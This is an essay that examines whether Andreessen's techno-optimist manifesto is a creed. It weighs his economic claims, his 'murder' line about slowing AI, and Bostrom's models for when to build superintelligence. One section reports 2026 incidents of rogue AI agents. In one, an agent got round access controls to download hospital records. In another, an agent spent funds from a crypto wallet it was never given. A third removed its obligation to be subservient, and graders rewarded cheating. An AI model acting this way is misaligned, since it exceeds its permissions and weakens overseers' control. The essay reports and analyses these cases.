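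Smith's argument for the factual belief starts from a point Andreessen also stresses, that inventors keep little of the value they create. At the 2 per cent Andreessen cites from Nordhaus, an invention worth $100 million to society earns its maker $2 million. If it costs $10 million to develop, no investor looking for a return will pay for it, although society would come out $90 million ahead. Smith infers that many worthwhile discoveries remain to be made and that governments should fund more research. Andreessen calls innovation philanthropic because of the same gap. Smith says that philanthropy is "wildly insufficient" for most social ills, and that love of innovation is just as inadequate a way to drive progress.

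Smith offers no proof for the moral belief. He writes that technology widens humanity's choices. He thinks people should have as much choice as possible, but calls this "just a moral intuition". He has to trust that societies will, in the long run, use their power to give individuals more choice too. China's digital surveillance severely tests that trust, and he worries about animals, who get no say. He ends by calling techno-optimism "a faith in humanity".

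Smith has the best reply to the complaint that techno-optimists ask for belief when they should give evidence. Every political outlook rests on some value that evidence can't prove, and Smith states his. Critics answered that Smith's position is not what Andreessen wrote, and they have a point. Smith's optimism depends on good policy, much of which Andreessen counts among his enemies, and plenty of pessimists could agree that technology will help if governments get the policy right.

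Smith more or less admits the gap, and he endorses mostly the manifesto's mood. He would take statism, bureaucracy and monopolies off its list of enemies. Government money helped to create the internet and the Covid vaccines, and the transistor and generative AI came from labs at Bell and Google, which he regards as monopolies. He also considers sustainability a core part of techno-optimism. To explain why, he imagines a small band of people living off a grove of fruit trees. They learn to cook and eat the seeds, grow fat for a while, and then run out of trees. His preferred remedy is more technology, in this case learning to plant orchards, but they have to care about sustainability to see that they have a problem.

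### Two cults

Andreessen called the AI-risk movement a cult in his June essay, before anyone called his manifesto a creed. *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote 'Why AI will save the world'* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington. He sorts people who want AI regulated into "Baptists" and "bootleggers", after the believers and smugglers who both favoured a ban on alcohol in the United States. The Baptists sincerely fear that AI will end humanity, while the bootleggers are executives who would profit from rules that keep out competitors.

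Andreessen says that attacking people's motives is not enough, and he promises to judge the arguments on their merits. He responds to the fear of extinction by saying that AI is mathematics and code, has no goals of its own, and will no more come alive than a toaster will. He also asks what result would ever prove the worriers wrong. He then questions their motives anyway because, he says, their demands are so extreme. He writes that some of them exaggerate the danger of their work to make it seem important, and that others are paid to worry. He also says that the movement has become a cult, and that California has produced thousands of cults.

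To show this, Andreessen copies Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism and adds AI examples in brackets. Millenarians expect a fundamental transformation of society, which he identifies as the arrival of AI. They think only dramatic events can change society's course, and his examples are AI bans and airstrikes on data centres. They also expect a devout few to bring about the change or survive it, and to be rewarded in a purified world. The comparison would explain how clever people reach drastic conclusions without secret knowledge, and a few AI-risk writers have proposed drastic measures.

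The definition does not fit the doomers neatly, however. Andreessen equates its "new, purified world" with "AI bans", which would leave the world roughly as it is. The beginning of the definition suits him at least as well as it suits them. He too expects AI to transform society, and he promises every child a tutor with "the machine version of infinite love". He even introduces himself as the bringer of "the good news", a line he used again in the manifesto. The humanities scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated Andreessen's essay page by page, observed that shouting "YOU'RE IN A CULT" does not answer the question of whether AI will kill everyone. Jacobs himself finds no such scenario plausible.

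Farrell agrees with Andreessen that his opponents are a cult, but thinks Andreessen has started one too. In his *Economist* essay he calls both cults "accidental by-products of science fiction". In 1993 the novelist Vernor Vinge predicted that people would create superhuman intelligence within three decades and so end ordinary human history. Optimists such as Ray Kurzweil looked forward to immortality. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded Silicon Valley's "rationalist" movement, feared the day of judgement, and his followers debated godlike machines much as medieval theologians debated angels. Schwarz's techno-eschatology also covers both camps. Farrell worries that the quarrel draws attention away from other questions. At the British government's AI summit in November 2023, extinction and transformation filled the main agenda, and other questions were left to a side event called the AI Fringe.

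One of Farrell's readers objected that his jokes about Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction and lack of formal training don't affect whether Yudkowsky's arguments are valid. Andreessen could say the same about jokes about his patron saints.

Farrell quotes effective accelerationism's description of itself as a "meta-religion". The word does not appear in the founders' *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, though they do write of "having faith in the dynamical adaptation process" and of following the "will of the universe", by which they mean the same energy-seeking tendency they use to explain the origin of life. On Twitter, Beff Jezos has called the movement "a meta-religion", but also "a memetic optimism virus", "a form of spirituality" and "not a cult". His first announcement, which The New Atlantis quotes, described it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". Farrell's quotation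 is accurate, but he takes a running joke rather seriously. The *Notes* are more earnest. In them, the founders express no particular attachment to biological life and want intelligence to move into other materials so that it can spread to the stars.

Baker-White's *Forbes* profile, *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite’s ‘E/Acc’ Movement?* (2023), exposed Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, and the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon* confirms this. The profile also reported that Andreessen and several dozen other prominent people in Silicon Valley had begun to align themselves with the movement. That does not make Andreessen answerable for its jokes. Apart from his saints and his good news, he tends to use religious words for the other side. He told Pethokoukis, for instance, that the young founders he meets want nothing to do with "the catechism of the Millennial".

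His firm, a16z, still promotes both sets of arguments. It reissued the manifesto podcast with Horowitz and Andreessen on 1 January 2026. Four days later it reissued *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation about the June essay, with a summary that calls fears of existential catastrophe "misplaced".

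## Does the manifesto argue its case, and does the label refute it?

Marx's charge that Andreessen puts faith in place of facts was common. In *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism* (2023), Jones wrote that Andreessen's kind of optimism leaves no room for doubt and is "more like blind faith". Jones also noted that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said much the same things at a conference a day later and caused far less outcry. The charge fits what the manifesto says about AI much better than what it says about markets, because Andreessen argues for his views on markets but mostly just asserts his views on AI.

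### Nordhaus and the 50:1 ratio

Under "Markets", Andreessen gives a number, names the economist who produced it and draws a conclusion, so a reader can check each step. The number comes from William Nordhaus's 2004 working paper *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*. A firm that finds a cheaper way to make something can keep the saving as extra profit or pass it on in lower prices. Nordhaus used 1948–2001 data on profits and productivity in American non-farm business to estimate how the gains were split. He concluded that innovators kept about 2.2 per cent. They initially captured only around 7 per cent, and he judged that this extra profit then shrank by about a fifth each year.

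Andreessen reports the estimate correctly, although his ratio is slightly too high, since 2.2 per cent works out at about 44:1. The finding supports much of his argument, because it means that customers have, on average, gained far more from new technology than the companies that introduced it.

That does not make innovation "inherently philanthropic". Philanthropists give their money away on purpose, whereas innovators lose most of their gains because rivals copy them and undercut their prices. The share innovators keep isn't inherent either, because a company with a long patent or a secure monopoly would keep more. Andreessen could probably accept both corrections, since he counts monopolies among his enemies and thinks markets prevent them.

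A bigger problem is that Nordhaus's figure is an average for a whole economy over half a century. *Yes, I am a techno-optimist*, an essay that agrees with much of the manifesto, quotes the journalist Matthew Yglesias on the "techno-optimist's fallacy". Yglesias accepts that technology has done people enormous good overall, but he thinks it is a mistake to infer from this that each new technology does good.

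Nordhaus's method also leaves out harm to people who take no part in the sale. OnlySky's *The blind, dangerous enthusiasm of a ‘Techno-Optimist’* mentions leaded petrol, which was useful to drivers and caused mass poisoning. Its makers may well have kept only a sliver of the benefit, but even when the gains are split 50:1, the total harm can be larger than the total benefit.

So Andreessen makes a real argument here, but its last step is weak. Economic essays often have this flaw, which can be explained without a theory of religion.

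### Nine statements about intelligence

The manifesto's section on intelligence contains nine statements that begin "We believe". Andreessen cites nobody and gives no figures in them, but he offers more support for some than for others.

| What Andreessen believes | Kind of statement | Support he gives |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence is the ultimate engine of progress | Reasoned claim | Smart people and smart societies do better on almost every measure |
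| Intelligence is in an upward spiral | Reasoned claim | More smart people take part, people combine with machines, and AI improves both |
| An intelligence takeoff is close | Bare assertion | None |
| AI is our Philosopher's Stone | Bare assertion | A metaphor about making sand think |
| AI is a universal problem solver | Bare assertion | A remark that we have many problems |
| AI can save lives | Reasoned claim | Examples such as car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire |
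| Slowing AI costs lives and is a form of murder | Value judgement based on a factual claim | The previous statement |
| Augmented intelligence matters as much as AI | Bare assertion | A promise of "geometric expansion" |
| Augmented intelligence raises wages and output without limit | Reasoned claim | A chain from productivity to wages, demand and supply |

Another reader might classify one or two of these statements differently. The first, for instance, ends with a value judgment, that we should expand intelligence as far as we can. But about half the statements come with some kind of reason, so Andreessen does more than assert. The reasons are weak, though. Smart people may do better than others on most measures without intelligence making "everything better", and the argument for "no upper bound" works only if every step holds forever.

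Andreessen calls AI a "universal problem solver", which is hard to reconcile with his claim that economic planning is "doomed to fail". OnlySky's writer asks why technology can solve every material problem except that one. Andreessen could answer with Hayek's view that a planner lacks information that only buyers and sellers have, and that more intelligence at the centre would not supply it. But then intelligence alone can't solve at least one problem, and AI is a less universal solver than he says.

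None of the nine statements mentions how greater intelligence could make things worse. Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur who also calls himself a techno-optimist, complained about this kind of omission. Jones quotes him as saying that optimists should be finding the risks and working on them, "not casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy".

### The answer to existential risk

In the manifesto, Andreessen puts existential risk on his list of enemies and says that people who hold the listed ideas suffer from *ressentiment*. Some of them may, but a resentful person can still be right about a danger. His only other response is to assert, in the passage on the techno-capital machine, that "All the machines work for us". He later adds that people "are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology".

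He gives no reason for either sentence, and he partly takes them back. Under "The Meaning of Life" he considers the complaint that machines remove choice from our lives by making decisions for us. He calls this "undoubtedly true" and says the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for it. Some people would accept that trade-off, but it concedes some of the control he elsewhere says we will always have. He had argued the point in his June 2023 essay, where he compared AI to a toaster, but he left that argument out of the manifesto.

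Andreessen's account of the history is also doubtful. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Existential risks* (2002) brought the term "existential risk" into academic use, so a campaign that began in about 1963, six decades before the manifesto, could hardly have used that name for most of that time.

A defender can reply that Andreessen wrote "under varying names", so the campaign may be older than this name for it. That is a fair reading, but it makes the claim very hard to test. Almost any worry about a technology since 1963 could count as part of the campaign, including worries that contradict each other. For example, Andreessen lists "existential risk" and "risk management" as two names for one thing, but Bostrom introduced existential risks partly by saying that ordinary risk management does not work on them.

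Bostrom also fits badly into a campaign "against technology and against life". He wrote in the abstract of his 2002 paper that machine intelligence and other new technologies bring "unprecedented opportunities and risks". He has recently argued for building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) fairly soon.

### "A form of murder"

Andreessen's line about murder is the manifesto's strongest moral claim about AI. The critic at OnlySky thinks the essay turns into religious faith at this point, because Andreessen treats an AI-guided utopia as certain and blames anyone who delays it for the suffering in the meantime. A communist equally sure of paradise after the revolution could accuse doubters of murder on the same grounds.

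Andreessen defended the line when Pethokoukis asked him about it. He used the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's distinction between the seen and the unseen to argue that people notice the harm a technology does but not the harm caused by its absence. He said millions of people die every year from the smoke of wood and other fuels they burn at home, because nobody has brought them modern energy. Few people in rich countries see it happen. He thinks the same applies to medical advances that fail to arrive because people hold AI back, and he called the resulting deaths "every bit as severe and important" as shootings.

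This is a good reply to anyone who thinks delay does no harm. It holds even if the future is uncertain, since a good chance of saving many lives is already worth a lot. It does not justify the word "murder", because a cautious regulator does not intend to kill anyone. Andreessen also leaves out the deaths that a future AI catastrophe could cause. Those deaths are unseen too, so he has to count them if unseen deaths count as much as seen ones.

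A simple sum shows how much the omission matters. Suppose that delaying AI by a year costs one million lives that it would otherwise have saved. About eight billion people are alive. If the delay lowers the probability of extinction by *p*, it saves 8 billion × *p* lives on average. The two sides balance when

*p* = 1 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.000125,

or 0.0125 percentage points, which is one chance in 8,000. The million is only an illustration, since nobody knows the real number, but the sum can be made far kinder to Andreessen. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Bostrom puts deaths from all causes at 170,000 a day, or about 62 million a year. If AI would have prevented every one of them, a year's delay would break even by lowering the risk by about 0.8 percentage points. Anyone who also cares about people not yet born would settle for less.

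An optimist can answer that *p* may be zero. A year's delay lowers the risk only if somebody uses the year to make AI safer. If researchers learn little, or if a less careful developer catches up, the million people die without any reduction in risk. The delay could even make things worse. This is a much better argument than the one in the manifesto, and Bostrom has worked it out in some detail.

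Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, and life expectancy rises to about 1,400 years. If *x* is the probability that it kills everyone at once, launching it now gives people more expected years of life than never launching it when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40. This is true for any *x* below about 97 per cent.

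The figure is startling, but it depends on treating 1,400 years as worth 35 times as much as 40. Bostrom points out that few people would toss a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately. His later models allow for this and also let people wait while safety research continues. Waiting is then worthwhile mainly when the danger is high and research reduces it at a moderate pace. Very fast research requires only a short wait, and very slow research usually achieves too little to justify a long one. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before releasing it fully, because researchers learn fastest once they have the real system to study. He warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good.

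Bostrom accounts for the risk that Andreessen leaves out and still ends up closer to him than to Yudkowsky, who with Nate Soares wants a worldwide ban on advanced AI. But even the short pause Bostrom recommends would count as murder by the manifesto's standard, which covers "any deceleration of AI".

His conclusion is also narrower than it looks, because he counts only the interests of people now alive. In his forum post of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he stressed that other important factors matter to an overall judgement. He had planned to add an analysis aimed at minimising existential risk, but set it aside because of length. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as a case for accelerationism, which he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

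### Do all the machines work for us?

Andreessen wrote his sentence about machines in 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot. Companies now also use AI agents, which browse websites, run programs and carry out long tasks with little supervision. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by mid-October 2026. Researchers call it misalignment when a model fails to follow instructions or does something its developers did not authorise and would not have wanted.

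In one case, which OpenAI rated critical, an agent tried to get hospital data from a government website that blocked its request. It got around the access controls and downloaded 24 years of records. The question of whether this was ethical came up repeatedly in its written reasoning. In another case, which happened in June and which OpenAI discovered in September, a model under test found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from it to finish its task. It reasoned beforehand that it could use the wallet because the details were public, and later that the funds were "effectively abandoned". One of the six cases in Forlini's September report, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, involved an agent removing the "obligation to be subservient".

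Other companies have similar problems. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an evaluator's list from 2026, includes 21 incidents from Anthropic's reports on its own models. The list leaves out tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and its compilers believe most of the publicly reported incidents happened in real use. This matters because sceptics often dismiss such behaviour as something researchers coax out of a model.

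These cases show that "All the machines work for us" is false as a generalisation. They also suggest why the problem is hard to remove. In the hospital case, the AI model that OpenAI used to grade the agent's work did not consistently mark the behaviour as wrong. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, whom Forlini quotes, thinks graders had rewarded successful cheating in earlier training, which made further cheating more likely.

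The nineteen cases are much weaker evidence about extinction. In the hospital and wallet cases, the agents were trying too hard to finish tasks that people had set them. The harm was limited, people eventually found out, and OpenAI says it has tightened its security and monitoring. We also can't work out a failure rate from nineteen cases without knowing how many tasks went well. Andreessen could say that he expects technology to develop this way, with people dealing with problems as they arise.

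An argument from these incidents to human extinction must also assume that far more capable systems will fail in similar ways, that the failures will be much more harmful, and that people won't be able to correct them in time. The incidents give some support to the first assumption, and OpenAI took months to notice several of them, which is a small reason to worry about the last. The incidents don't establish the conclusion, but they do raise a question that needs an answer, and Andreessen answered it in one sentence.

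### What the word "creed" can show

None of this evidence concerns religion. A true statement such as "vaccines prevent pandemics" remains true when people recite it in chorus or put "We believe" in front of it. Calling the manifesto a creed therefore refutes none of its claims. The accuracy of Nordhaus's estimate depends on his data, and the accuracy of the line about murder depends on the numbers.

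The comparison is also very easy to make. In *Is Everything A Religion?*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2015) responded to a claim that environmentalism is a religion, with wasted energy as a sin and recycling as a ritual. He tried the same method on the least religious things he could think of and found that it worked on all of them. Medicine has priests in white robes. Not stepping in front of buses has a commandment, a ritual of looking both ways, and crosswalks as holy places. By these rules, any famous person becomes a guru and any hope or fear about the future becomes an eschatology.

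Critics of the manifesto have a somewhat better case than this, because Andreessen himself named patron saints and claimed to bring good news. Alexander also thinks his own joke goes a little too far, since some movements organise more of their members' lives than others. But he would rather call these "belief-based" communities, because the word "religion" lets a speaker suggest that people believe blindly without having to show it. *Is rationalism a religion*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes the same complaint, that people use the word to imply a movement is dogmatic "without directly claiming it".

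Critics who call the manifesto a creed can state the charge directly and then check it. If "creed" means that Andreessen gives no reasons, the label is wrong about much of the economics and right about existential risk. It may also mean that he protects his beliefs from counter-evidence. Alexander thinks this is a real danger in any community built on shared beliefs, because members take evidence against those beliefs as an attack on themselves.

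The manifesto has some of this protection built in. Andreessen holds that more technology can solve any material problem, including those that technology caused, so he can treat every failure as a reason for more technology and every unsolved problem as one that nobody has solved yet. He also promises to explain to worried people "that their fears are unwarranted", which judges their fears before hearing them, and he treats their objections as symptoms of *ressentiment*. But he praises free inquiry and has accepted a good objection to at least one of his own lines. The protection is strongest around AI risk, where he also gives the fewest reasons.

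The label can also help a reader judge how much weight to give to agreement among believers. If a hundred people hold a belief because they belong to the same movement, their agreement is not a hundred separate pieces of evidence for it. Their confidence then counts for less, but that is not evidence against the belief.

Andreessen's charge, in his June essay, that the AI-risk movement is a cult doesn't refute its case either. Even if the movement were a cult, with leaders, jargon and a date for the end of the world, AI might still be dangerous. The test is whether the people who worry about AI give reasons and let evidence count against them. Many do give reasons. Bostrom states his assumptions and shows how changing them changes the answer, and anyone can look through the agent incidents.

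Their record on counter-evidence is more mixed. Somebody who is sure of doom can explain away every well-behaved system by saying that it is not yet capable enough or is hiding its aims. Either could be true, but if no result would count against the fear, Andreessen is right to ask what would prove it wrong. Bostrom partly answers this with one of his models, in which developers test the system repeatedly, release it sooner if it keeps passing and hold it back if it keeps failing. He admits that it would be hard to tell a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one with such tests, but the results would still change what he recommends.
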